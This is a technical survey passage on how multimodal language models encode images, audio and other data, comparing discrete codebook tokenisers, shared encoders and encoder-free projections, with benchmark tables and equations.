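Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, describe the usual design. An encoder network turns an image into a grid of vectors, for example one for every block of 16 by 16 pixels. The codebook holds B other vectors, e₁ to e_B. For the vector f at each grid position, the tokeniser finds the closest entry,

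k = argmin_j ‖f − e_j‖²

and stores only its number, k. A decoder network later looks up the entries and rebuilds the picture from them.

Suppose f is (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The squared distances from f are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the tokeniser stores 1, the index of the nearest vector. The decoder receives (1, 0), and the difference between that vector and f is lost.

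The encoder, codebook and decoder train together. With z as the chosen entry, the loss is

loss = ‖sg(f) − z‖² + β ‖f − sg(z)‖² + L_pixel + L_perceptual + L_adversarial

where β is a constant and sg means that training treats the term in brackets as fixed. The first term moves codebook entries towards the encoder's vectors, and the second moves the encoder's vectors towards the entries. The last three penalise wrong pixel values, differences in the features that an image network extracts, and flaws that let another network, the discriminator, tell rebuilt images from real ones. None of them refers to what the picture shows.

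Large codebooks used to be hard to train because each training step updated only the entries that some vector had selected, so many stayed unused. A newer method, index backpropagation quantisation, updates every entry at each step, which keeps entries in use even in codebooks with more than 100,000 of them.

Once the tokeniser is finished, its numbers join the text vocabulary. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, did this for Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss public institutions. Its text vocabulary has 131,072 entries. They added 200 reserved slots, some of which mark where an image or a row of an image ends, then 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes, for a total of 266,440. Code 5 in the image codebook is token 131,277 in the shared vocabulary. One transformer can then train on the objective

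loss = −(1/T) Σ w(t) log p(s(t) | all earlier tokens)

where s(t) is the token at position t, whatever its modality, T is the number of tokens and w(t) is a weight. If the model predicts image codes, the tokeniser's decoder turns them into a picture.

### How much of an image survives

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values of 8 bits each, or about 6.3 million bits. A token from a codebook with B entries carries at most log₂ B bits. The table applies this limit to the tokenisers of Chameleon (Meta, 2024), Emu3 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and its successor Emu3.5 (2025), which all put images and text in one vocabulary. Apertus 1.5 uses the Emu3.5 tokeniser.

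| Tokeniser | Pixels per token | Codebook entries | Tokens | Bits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 16 × 16 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 13,312 | 473-fold |
| Emu3 | 8 × 8 | 32,768 | 4,096 | 61,440 | 102-fold |
| Emu3.5 | 16 × 16 | 131,072 | 1,024 | 17,408 | 361-fold |

Some of the reduction loses no information, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of each other's information. But lossless formats typically shrink a photograph only two- or threefold, so most of the reduction comes from discarding detail.

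Enlarging the codebook alone adds little capacity. Doubling the number of entries adds one bit per token, while halving the side of each block quadruples the number of tokens. For 1,024 tokens to carry as many bits as Emu3's 4,096, each would need 60 bits, which would require a codebook with 2⁶⁰ entries.

Tokenising compresses sound even more. The audio tokeniser in Apertus 1.5 replaces every 600 samples with one of 4,096 codes, producing 40 tokens per second. If each sample has 16 bits, this reduces 9,600 bits to 12, a factor of 800. A minute of speech still takes 2,400 tokens, perhaps ten times as many as its transcript.

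### From Gato to Emu3

Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022, was an early attempt to process very different kinds of data with one set of weights. It chatted, captioned images, played Atari games and controlled a robot arm. Text used the first 32,000 token IDs in its vocabulary. Joint angles, torques and other continuous readings were scaled logarithmically and sorted into 1,024 equal bins, with IDs starting at 32,000. A small network turned each image patch directly into a vector, without a codebook. Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of its 604 tasks.

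Chameleon extended the shared vocabulary to images and trained on them from the start, in versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters. Training was unstable, and Meta's researchers traced the problem to the softmax at the model's output. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

softmax(z + c) = softmax(z)

The loss therefore does little to stop the scores from drifting upwards. Text and image tokens differ greatly in how predictable they are, and the researchers found that when the two shared weights, each modality slightly increased the size of the internal vectors. Eventually the values became too large for the 16-bit format to represent well, and training diverged. Normalising the queries and keys before every attention step, together with dropout (randomly zeroing some values during training), stabilised the smaller model. The larger model also needed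 its normalisation steps moved within each layer.

Emu3 has 8 billion parameters and the architecture of an ordinary language model, apart from a larger embedding table with 184,622 entries. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained it from random weights in two stages. The first used text and images in sequences of up to 5,120 tokens, enough for one picture and its caption. The second added video and raised the limit to 131,072 tokens. The tokeniser uses as many tokens for four video frames as for one still image, so five seconds of video at 24 frames per second and 512 by 512 pixels takes 122,880 tokens, just under the limit. Image and video tokens had half the weight of text tokens in the loss, so that they would not dominate training.

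The pretrained model was then fine-tuned separately to generate images and to answer questions about them. The loss counted only visual tokens for image generation and ignored them for question answering. The main results therefore come from different versions of one pretrained model. On GenEval, which checks whether a generated image matches its description, *Emu3* reports 0.66, against 0.39 for Chameleon and 0.55 for SDXL, a leading open image generator of the time. GPT-4V helped Emu3's score by expanding the short prompts. On VBench, a video generation benchmark, Emu3 scored 80.96, slightly behind the best commercial system at 82.32.

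On questions about images, Emu3 was competitive with LLaVA-1.6, which joins a language model to a pretrained image encoder. Emu3 scored higher on the text-reading test OCRBench (687 against 532), but lower on VQAv2, which asks general questions about photographs (75.1% against 81.8%), and on the multiple-choice test MMBench (58.5% against 67.4%). A published version of the Emu3 work followed in 2026.

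Emu3.5 kept the single next-token objective and trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) credits this family of models with handling many combinations of input and output through one vocabulary and one objective, but notes that errors accumulate when they generate long sequences token by token. One model, Video-LaVIT, addresses the length of video sequences by tokenising key frames and motion separately.

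### Apertus 1.5

Unlike Emu3, Apertus 1.5 started from finished text models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues converted all the images and sound to tokens once, before training, so no image or audio encoder had to run alongside the language model. Training ran at 5,474 tokens per second per processor, within the range they measured when training on text alone.

Discrete codes also let the model learn from images without captions, because it can predict the next code in a picture the same way it predicts the next word. The table breaks down the smaller model's training tokens, in billions, before a final extension to longer inputs. In the second and third stages, the image and audio columns include captions and transcripts.

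| Stage | Images | Audio | Text only | Tokens that the model had to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Images and sound without text | 367 | 110 | 328 | All modalities |
| 2. Images and sound paired with text | 852 | 89 | 1,861 | Text |
| 3. Higher-quality data | 78 | 95 | 230 | Text |

This training order is based on a controlled study by Kreft that Xu and colleagues summarise. Kreft added the Emu3.5 tokeniser to Llama 3.2 3B, a small text model, and varied how much it trained on images alone before it saw captions. Training on about 57 billion image tokens in this first stage, rather than none, raised accuracy on document questions (DocVQA) from 67% to 71% and on questions about objects and their relations (GQA) from 50% to 54%. Larger amounts began to damage the model's text abilities. In the captioned stage, giving image and text tokens equal weight scored far below every other setting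 on nearly every group of image benchmarks, and not predicting image tokens gave the best image understanding.

The finished Apertus models therefore take in images and sound but produce only text. Xu and colleagues removed the unused image and audio entries from the output layer, so the vocabulary is shared only at the input. This is less unified than Emu3's design, but it suits a model meant for answering questions.

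The audio results are uneven. On clear English recordings, the 8-billion model got 6.6% of words wrong, compared with 1.3% for Kimi-Audio and 2.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni, which both use dedicated audio encoders. Its error rate was lower than Kimi-Audio's on eight long talks (36.0% against 61.8%) and on Polish (43.9% against 65.3%). It did no better than guessing at sorting sounds such as coughs and laughter into six classes, while Qwen2.5-Omni reached 92.2%. The codebook may lose the relevant detail, but the fine-tuning data contained speech and no environmental sounds or music, which could equally explain the failure.

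### Image tokenisers as "visual languages"

Finished models differ in their training as well as their tokenisers, so Li and colleagues varied only the tokeniser. They added the codes of one of seven tokenisers to Qwen3 text models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and continued training on up to 60 million samples, mostly captioned images. Each 256 by 256 pixel image became 256 tokens. They measured the loss separately on plain text, on images, on images given a caption, and on captions given an image, and then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions.

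The first design choice they tested was the discriminator, using the GigaTok tokeniser, and the second was semantic supervision, using UniTok. Semantic supervision adds a term to the tokeniser's loss that rewards it for matching images to their captions, so the codes have to carry some meaning. The table shows results for the smallest language model. Reconstruction distance compares the statistics of original and rebuilt images. Lower is better in every column except the last. The two pairs used different learning rates, so only comparisons within a pair are fair.

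| Tokeniser | Reconstruction distance | Text loss | Caption loss | Image loss, given caption | VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaTok | 0.81 | 2.937 | 1.661 | 7.416 | 52.25 |
| GigaTok, stronger discriminator | 0.51 | 2.949 | 1.660 | 7.437 | 51.31 |
| UniTok | 1.86 | 2.883 | 1.670 | 6.264 | 57.21 |
| UniTok, semantic supervision | 2.23 | 2.873 | 1.655 | 5.848 | 61.28 |

The stronger discriminator made image reconstruction more faithful but question answering slightly worse, whereas semantic supervision made reconstruction less faithful but raised VQAv2 accuracy by four points. Li and colleagues found that with semantic supervision, captioning improved most for words naming visible objects, but the sequences of image codes did not become consistently more regular. They describe this as better visual words with no clear sign of a simpler visual grammar.

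Li and colleagues compared codebooks of 1,024, 8,192 and 16,384 entries. They divided the loss on image tokens by log₂ B, where B is the codebook size, because the right token is harder to predict when there are more to choose from. By this measure, tokens from the 8,192-entry codebook were the easiest for the language model to predict, but the 16,384-entry codebook gave the best results after fine-tuning, possibly because it reconstructed images more accurately. They did not test larger codebooks.

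The choice of image tokeniser also changed how well the model predicted plain text, even though the text data and text tokeniser stayed the same. The difference between the UniTok versions was only 0.01. The effect largely vanished when the model no longer had to predict image tokens, so the cause is that objective, not captioning. Khandelwal and colleagues expected the interference they measured between modalities to depend on the tokenisers, and this result is direct evidence that it does. It also fits the decision to stop Apertus 1.5 from predicting image tokens after the first stage.

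### Merging frequent image tokens

Byte-pair encoding works on a grid of image codes as well as on text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding via Byte-Pair Visual Encoding*, start from a codebook of about 8,000 entries and add 8,000 or 16,000 merged tokens. In a picture, two codes can be neighbours side by side or one above the other, so they rank each pair of codes a and b by

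P(a, b) = F(a, b) + α S(a, b)

where F is how often the pair occurs, α is a weight and S measures how consistently the two codes keep the same relative position. For each occurrence, S compares the step from a to b, written as a vector u, with its average ū:

S = average of exp( −‖u − ū‖² / 2σ² )

where σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. If b is always directly below a, S is 1. If b is below a half of the time and to the right of it otherwise, S falls to about 0.78 with σ = 1. The highest-ranked pair becomes the next merged token.

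They added these tokens to a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained only the new embeddings first, then the embeddings and the first quarter of the layers, and finally the whole model. The table compares the resulting model, Being-VL-0.5, with two models that use image encoders. All scores are percentages. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

| Model | VQAv2 | MMBench | POPE |
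|---|---|---|---|
| Being-VL-0.5, no merging | 54.3 | 38.2 | 76.1 |
| Being-VL-0.5, 8,000 merged tokens | 80.2 | 71.8 | 84.3 |
| Being-VL-0.5, 16,000 merged tokens | 80.6 | 72.1 | 86.0 |
| LLaVA-Next (image encoder) | 81.8 | 67.4 | 86.5 |
| VILA-1.5 (image encoder) | 80.9 | 72.3 | 84.4 |

A merged token cannot contain more information than the codes it replaces, so the 26-point gain on VQAv2 means that the unmerged model was failing to use information it already had. The information lost in the codebook was therefore not the main obstacle on general questions. Merging is not essential, since Emu3 scored 75.1% on the same benchmark without it, after far more image training. Merging probably helps by reducing the data a model needs to learn what the codes mean, as with the frequent fragments that Guo and colleagues merged in molecules.

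The larger set of merged tokens helped only with more than about 1.5 times the standard amount of training data, and many of its entries remained almost inactive. The order of training also mattered, since training everything at once on a fixed mixture of data lowered the average score on perception tasks from 80.3 to 71.2.

### Reading and fine detail

The main objection to codebooks is that they discard details needed to answer some questions. An image of a lawn is still recognisable without fine detail, but losing it can make a 3 look like an 8. Meta's researchers acknowledged that Chameleon's tokeniser was poor at reconstructing images with a lot of text, which limited how well the model could read text in images.

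Developers have largely acted on this objection. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the leading models for understanding images mostly limit this loss by using continuous vectors, usually from a dedicated image encoder. None of the 16 models the paper lists that accept several modalities and answer in text uses discrete codes. Among 15 models that also produce images or sound, it marks nine as discrete, though Xu and colleagues describe one of the nine, SenseNova-U1, as working directly on pixels. Codebooks remain attractive mainly for generation, because picking the next code is the same operation as picking the next word.

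When choosing between the Emu3 and Emu3.5 tokenisers, Xu and colleagues measured the loss by rebuilding 350 training images with each. Emu3 used about 8,400 tokens per image and Emu3.5 a quarter as many. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 26.7 decibels for Emu3 and 24.0 for Emu3.5, which corresponds to typical pixel errors of roughly 12 and 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The gap was widest for charts, medical images and documents, at 3 to 4 decibels. They chose Emu3.5 because the same token budget covers about four times as many images, but they say its coarser grid is probably why Apertus 1.5 still trails in reading text.

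The next table gives their results, in per cent, for models of similar size. Apertus 1.5 and Emu3 use codebooks, while Molmo2 and Qwen2.5-VL use image encoders.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B | Emu3 8B | Molmo2 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (VQAv2) | 76.9 | 73.7 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 78.7 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 86.0 |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 84.8 | 72.8 | 69.1 | 95.1 |
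| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 53.0 | 36.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Small details in large photographs (V*Bench) | 63.4 | 52.4 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| Simple geometric figures (VLMsAreBlind) | 68.9 | 15.5 | 58.9 | 52.0 |

Apertus scores 6 points below Qwen2.5-VL on general questions, 17 below on small details and 29 below on infographics, much as the objection predicts. But Apertus beats Molmo2 by 16 points on scanned documents, and it beats Emu3 in every row despite its coarser tokeniser. It leads all three on geometric figures, which seem to need precise perception. The models had different training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the codebook, but it does show that training can outweigh a fourfold difference in tokens per image. A cleaner test would train one language model twice on the same images, once with codes and once with the encoder's unrounded vectors.

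Defenders of codebooks reply that larger or meaning-aware ones narrow the gap. Li and colleagues' results support this for general questions, where both the largest codebook and semantic supervision helped. The case is weaker for reading text in images. Captions rarely mention small print, so training a tokeniser on captions does little to preserve it, and Li and colleagues found that caption loss predicted performance less consistently on these tasks. VILA-U, another model with a discrete vocabulary, trains its tokeniser both to match language and to rebuild the picture, with the aim of preserving meaning and visual detail. Sources disagree about how the Emu3.5 tokeniser, which Apertus 1.5 uses, was trained. Xu and colleagues describe it as trained only to rebuild pixels, while Li and colleagues write that its training included a semantic loss.

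Using more tokens is the surest remedy, but it takes more compute. Emu3 did well on OCRBench partly because its fine-tuning accepted images of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or 16,384 tokens. At that length, the codebook loses much of its advantage over finer encodings.

### Tables, graphs and series

Apertus 1.5 has a shared vocabulary but needs separate tokenisers for text, images and audio. Each comes from a different project, was trained on its own data and discards different information. The image tokeniser is designed for a grid in which nearby pixels are related. The audio tokeniser takes a single channel at 24,000 samples per second, and its users have to adjust the volume of each clip to match its training data. The transformer no longer has to handle these differences because the tokenisers already do.

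An and colleagues compare models across four modalities: text, images, audio and video. The models from Chameleon to Apertus 1.5 have no codes for tables, graphs or general numeric series, and receive such data as text or as pictures of charts. Gato is a partial exception because its vocabulary included bins for sensor readings as well as words. The first version of the forecasting model Chronos also sorted rescaled readings into about 4,000 bins and predicted the next bin, but its vocabulary contained no words.

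Binning a series is easy, but it loses precision, and how much that matters depends on the question. With 1,024 equal bins for incomes between 0 and 200,000, each bin is about 195 wide, so 32,500 and 32,600 become the same token. That would hardly matter for predicting who owns a car, but it would make a question about the exact amount impossible to answer reliably. The compressed series in *TimeOmni-o1* had the same weakness.

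Graphs and tables are harder to turn into discrete tokens, because a codebook is a list of recurring pieces. There are billions of photographs with the same three numbers per pixel, but two tables may have no column in common. Guo and colleagues built a finite vocabulary for graphs, but they built a separate one for each dataset.

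## Separate input layers feeding one shared transformer

Codebook tokenisers must be trained separately before the main model. A simpler design gives each modality a small input layer that turns raw data into vectors without a codebook, and sends all the vectors through one shared transformer. The encodings differ only in the first step.

### Meta-Transformer and Omni-C

Meta-Transformer, which Zhang, Gong and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early and unusually broad version of this design, covering 12 modalities, including tables and time series. A tokeniser for each modality produces vectors of the same length. One transformer, trained to match images with captions and then frozen, processes these vectors, and a small output layer gives the answer.

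The design resembles the frozen GPT-2 of Lu and colleagues, but its weights were learned from images instead of text. It raises the same doubts about how much freezing reduces accuracy and how much the pretraining contributes.

In *Omni-C*, Lau, Rehman and colleagues (2026) trained the shared transformer on images, sound and text together instead of freezing it. An image enters as 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, a sound clip as 32 patches of a spectrogram, and a text as up to 256 word pieces. Each modality has its own input layer and position embeddings. Training needs no labels or captions. The researchers made two altered versions of each item, such as two crops of a photograph, and adjusted the model to make the two versions' vectors more similar to each other than to those of other items. Each modality contributed about 1.28 million examples.

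For comparison, Lau and colleagues trained a separate encoder on each modality with the same method. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on nine image tasks, four sound tasks and four text tasks. Each cell shows the separate encoder's accuracy first and the shared encoder's second.

| Further training | Images | Sound | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 / 35.7 | 13.0 / 9.9 | 42.7 / 34.7 |
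| A classifier on top of the frozen encoder | 64.7 / 63.6 | 33.1 / 34.9 | 60.9 / 61.3 |
| Fine-tuning of about 12% of the weights | 84.1 / 82.1 | 61.1 / 58.1 | 84.3 / 81.7 |

With only a classifier on top, the shared encoder roughly matches the separate ones. Lau and colleagues conclude that light further training largely recovers what sharing loses. The fine-tuning results fit this conclusion less well, because the separate encoders also improve and stay 2 to 3 points ahead in all three modalities. The clearest benefit of sharing is lower memory use, since a task that combines images and text needs 112 million parameters instead of 196 million.

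During pretraining, the shared encoder also needed a separate small output network for each modality to compute the vectors that the objective compares. When Lau and colleagues used one output network for all modalities, the embeddings of sound and text overlapped, and the image score with a frozen encoder fell from 63.6% to 58.7%.

### Omni-Encoder

Omni-Encoder, from Alibaba, adds video and trains on far more data. In *When Does Sharing Work?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from SigLIP 2, a vision transformer pretrained to match images with text, and trained it further on 170 million images, 42 million videos, 42 million sound clips and 30 million videos with sound, all paired with text.

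1. **Cut up the input.** For video, one token covers a block of 14 by 14 pixels across two consecutive frames. A still image counts as two identical frames. Sound has its own tokeniser, which takes a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands and slides filters along the time axis only. Each of its tokens, at most 512 per clip, covers all 128 bands for a short moment.
2. **Add positions.** Every token has three coordinates, for time, height and width. The time coordinate of a video frame is its timestamp in seconds, and that of an image is zero. A sound token has no height or width, so its timestamp fills all three places.
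3. **Interleave.** For a video with sound, the model divides eight frames into four segments and the soundtrack into four matching segments. It places each video segment directly before its sound.
4. **Compare with text.** The shared transformer turns the input into one vector z, and a text encoder turns each description into a vector u. For a batch of N pairs, the loss is

   loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( yᵢⱼ (a zᵢ · uⱼ + b) )

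   where σ converts a score into a probability, a and b are learned numbers, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if input i belongs with text j and −1 otherwise.
5. **Add up the gradients.** Each training step processes a batch of images, one of videos, one of sound and one of videos with sound, in a ratio of 64 to 16 to 64 to 16. The model changes its weights only after summing the corrections from all four.

The timestamps take effect inside attention, where the model rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to their position. The part of the attention score that comes from one such pair is then proportional to

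cos( φ + ω (t₁ − t₂) )

where t₁ and t₂ are the two timestamps, φ is the angle between the pairs before rotation and ω is a fixed speed. Only the difference in time matters, so a bark at 2 seconds lines up with the video frame at 2 seconds. With frame numbers as positions, that frame would be number 2 in a video sampled once a second and number 10 in one sampled five times a second.

Sun and colleagues tested one set of weights on 16 benchmarks without further training. The first four rows of the table give classification accuracy in per cent. The others give the percentage of searches in which the right item came first.

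| Benchmark | Omni-Encoder | Best model for one modality | Best other model for several |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.1 | 84.1 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 84.1 | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 72.0 | 75.5 | 70.0 |
| COCO, image from text | 54.7 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| COCO, text from image | 74.3 | 71.7 | 76.8 |
| AudioCaps (sound) | 42.2 | 41.7 | 23.8 |
| Clotho (sound) | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
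| DiDeMo (video) | 48.3 | 35.2 | 59.6 |
| MSR-VTT (video) | 54.2 | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| ActivityNet (video) | 53.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| YouCook2 (video) | 30.7 | 18.8 | 34.7 |
| VALOR (video) | 60.4 | 35.7 | 67.2 |
| VATEX (video) | 55.1 | 57.7 | 52.0 |
| VALOR (video with sound) | 68.5 | – | 73.4 |
| VATEX (video with sound) | 72.4 | – | 60.6 |

Omni-Encoder beat the best single-modality model on 7 of the 14 benchmarks with one for comparison and tied on another, a strong result for one set of weights. However, its lead on AudioCaps is small, and Sun and colleagues rescaled scores before ranking the results only for sound searches.

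Sun and colleagues also state that joint training improves each modality over a separately trained counterpart, but their experiments don't establish this. The single-modality models in their table come from other groups and differ in size and training data, and they report no version of Omni-Encoder trained on one modality alone. The closest comparison is with the image model they started from. Omni-Encoder scored 4.8 points higher than that model on ImageNet-A and 2.6 higher on finding the text for an image, but 1.0 lower on ImageNet, 1.7 lower on ImageNet-V2 and 3.5 lower on ImageNet-Sketch. The extra 170 million captioned images could explain the gains without any contribution from sound or video. Lau and colleagues did train separate counterparts, and found that sharing mostly reduced accuracy slightly.

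### Whether sound needs its own tokeniser

Sun and colleagues argue that tokenisers "must remain modality-native". A musical note at 200 hertz also has energy at 400, 600 and 800 hertz, which lie far apart on a spectrogram. An image patch 14 rows high would cover only about a ninth of the spectrogram's 128 frequency bands, so it would split the note across several tokens.

The argument is reasonable, but they support it only with earlier audio research and report no experiment in which sound goes through the image tokeniser. Attention could also reunite the scattered parts of a note in later layers. Other shared encoders from 2026 cut spectrograms into square patches. *AV-JEPA* (2026) turns a spectrogram of 128 bands by 801 time steps into 400 patches of 16 by 16, and *MJEPA* (2026) and Omni-C also use two-dimensional patches for sound. All three still train a separate input layer for sound.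 Current practice therefore supports giving sound its own input weights more clearly than it supports any particular token shape.

The missing experiment would simply be to copy a spectrogram into three colour channels, as VisionTS does with time series, and pass it through Omni-Encoder's image tokeniser, keeping everything else the same.

### Replacing the encoder with a projection

The input layer can shrink much further. Most of the Google models described in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) have a pretrained vision encoder whose weights stay frozen during pretraining. The 12-billion-parameter version has no encoder. It cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and multiplies the 6,912 values in each patch by one matrix to get a vector of 3,840 numbers. It then adds an embedding for the patch's row and column. For sound, it multiplies every 40 milliseconds of raw audio (640 samples)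 by another matrix. The vision part of this input layer has 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million for the encoder in the larger models.

The family allows a rough comparison because its models also ran at two image resolutions. A limit of 1,120 tokens per image corresponds to about 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, and a limit of 280 tokens to about 800 by 800. InfographicVQA consists of questions about infographics and is scored in per cent. OmniDocBench tests how well a model transcribes documents, and lower scores are better.

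| Model | Vision encoder | InfographicVQA, 1,120 tokens | InfographicVQA, 280 tokens | OmniDocBench, 1,120 tokens | OmniDocBench, 280 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (4.5 billion) | 150 million | 70.0 | 54.8 | 0.181 | 0.307 |
| Gemma 4 12B | None | 88.4 | 58.7 | 0.164 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 550 million | 89.3 | 77.8 | 0.149 | 0.269 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 550 million | 92.0 | 82.8 | 0.131 | 0.201 |

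At the higher resolution, the 12B model scores within a point of the 26B model on infographics. At the lower resolution, it loses 30 points, while the others lose 9 to 15, and it transcribes documents worse than a model less than half its size. One likely reason is that the other models' encoders compare patches of 16 by 16 pixels with one another before merging nine of them into a token, whereas the 12B model compresses each 48 by 48 block before any comparison. That would reduce accuracy on small letters but not on large ones. The models also differ in size and training, so the table is only suggestive.

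The results for sound are mixed as well. On six languages that both models translated from speech into English, the 12B model averaged 41.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the much smaller E4B, which has an audio encoder, averaged 41.0. When transcribing English recordings from the GigaSpeech collection, the 12B model got 23.9% of words wrong and E4B got 11.1% wrong.

In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), which cites those transcription figures, Harwath, Raj and colleagues examined how the 12B model processes sound without an encoder. They paired the same recordings with different texts and pictures and compared the vectors for the sound at every layer. Through the first 12 of the 48 layers, these vectors hardly changed when the accompanying text or picture did. The model mostly processed the sound by itself first, though it could have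 mixed the modalities from the first layer.

They then ran the text, picture and sound through the early layers separately, joined the results and let the remaining layers answer questions that required both the picture and the sound. Joining them at any point up to about layer 12 gave roughly the normal accuracy of 40.4%. Joining them later lowered accuracy, eventually to the 25% expected from guessing. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, a model without encoders, showed a similar but smaller drop.

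After three layers, Gemma's vectors for sound closely matched a standard spectrogram (similarity 0.95 out of 1), although the model receives only raw samples. This weakens the claim that sound needs a specially designed tokeniser, since a large network can learn that step from data. But learning it this way is inefficient. The first 12 layers hold 2.73 billion parameters, and Harwath and colleagues found that a copy with 200 million, trained to imitate how those layers process sound, kept most of their performance.

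SenseNova-U1, from April 2026, extends the approach to output by both taking in and producing text and images, working directly on pixels. An and colleagues list 18 billion parameters for the model, of which 8 billion are effective. Its full name ends in "MoT", the usual abbreviation for mixture of transformers, a design with separate weights for different kinds of token. It probably therefore shares less of its network than Gemma 4 12B does.

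### Testing what an encoder contributes

Some developers have kept encoders or gone back to them. Google's *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) has separate encoders for images and sound, and Inkling 2 Small, the successor to Inkling, has a vision encoder with 292 million parameters. An encoder differs from a plain projection in several ways at once: it brings weights learned in earlier training, gives images parameters that text doesn't use, and processes the image before it can interact with text.

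In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested these differences one at a time. They trained every part of every model from scratch on a common pool of data and gave each design the same total computation, including any pretraining of the encoder. An encoder trained together with the rest of the model did as well as encoders pretrained in four different ways. Pretraining gave no advantage on image questions even when its computation didn't count towards the total.

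Dedicated parameters did make a difference. The next table shows where Brown and colleagues placed 0.4 billion extra parameters in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the average scores in per cent.

| Extra parameters | Image questions | Charts and text in images | Text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain projection) | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| Encoder before the shared layers | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
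| All shared layers made wider | 38.6 | 29.3 | 51.3 |
| First eight layers, image tokens only | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Last eight layers, image tokens only | 35.1 | 23.3 | 49.8 |
| First eight layers, all tokens | 42.3 | 30.8 | 51.2 |

Making the whole model bigger did not close the gap, but parameters reserved for images did, even inside the shared transformer. In the versions with reserved parameters, a chosen layer computes

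h′ = h + F(h) + m ΔF(h)

where h is the vector of a token, F is the part of the layer that all tokens use, ΔF is the added part, and m is 1 for an image token and 0 for a text token. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The added part worked only in the earliest layers, where the vectors are still close to raw pixels. This fits the finding that the early layers of Gemma 4 12B act as an encoder by themselves.

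Across five model sizes from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, the plain projection needed about three times as much computation as the encoder to reach the same score on image questions. These models are small by current standards, and Brown and colleagues tested only images and text, so the gap may be smaller in a much larger model. Their results are still evidence against giving images only a single matrix of their own, because the shared layers then have to do the work of an encoder with weights that also process text.

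### Competition for the same weights

During training, a shared weight receives a correction from each modality, and the corrections can conflict. Suppose the images in a training step would raise a weight by 3 units and the sound clips would lower it by 1. The combined update raises it by 2, which helps images and hurts sound. Summing the corrections before each update, as Omni-Encoder does, keeps the weight from swinging back and forth, but it still moves in the direction of the larger correction. Sun and colleagues call the summing central to stable training, though they report no training run without it.

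Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, can measure this competition. Aghajanyan and colleagues derived such laws for mixed modalities in 2023 from more than 250 training runs on seven modalities. They combined the formulas for each modality alone with an interaction term that raises the predicted loss when two modalities compete and lowers it when they help each other. Speech and text no longer competed at 30 billion parameters, where a model trained on both clearly outperformed the corresponding single-modality models.

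In 2025, Shukor and colleagues published scaling laws for native multimodal models, which are trained on several modalities from the start. Models without a vision encoder did as well as models with one or slightly better, mainly at small sizes, which would suggest that sharing the weights does little harm to performance.

Brown and colleagues, who found the opposite, give two reasons for the disagreement. The encoder in the 2025 study may have learned too slowly because its learning rate was too low. The study also fitted its laws to the average loss across plain text, documents that mix text and images, and captions. Text loss hardly differs between the designs, so averaging hides a difference in vision. When Brown and colleagues looked only at the loss on captions of unseen images, the models without encoders did worse than those with encoders, as they did on questions about images.

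The last row of the table above is more direct evidence of competition. Both versions add 0.4 billion parameters to the first eight layers. Letting all tokens use them, instead of only image tokens, lowered the model's score on image questions from 45.0% to 42.3% and raised its text score from 50.4% to 51.2%. The encoding was the same in both versions, so the difference comes from which tokens train and use the weights.

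Competition also depends on which modalities share the weights. Lau and colleagues found that an encoder trained on images and sound scored 36.2% on the sound tasks with its weights frozen, against 33.1% for one trained on sound alone. Adding text lowered the score to 34.9%. Images may combine better with sound than text does because spectrograms and photographs both enter as grids of patches, but one experiment can't establish that.

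### Mistakes on easy pictures

Even the strongest models still make visual errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Claude Fable 5.2, an AI model, classified the wrong answers from all 18 models and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A second model attributed nearly the same share of errors to perception overall.

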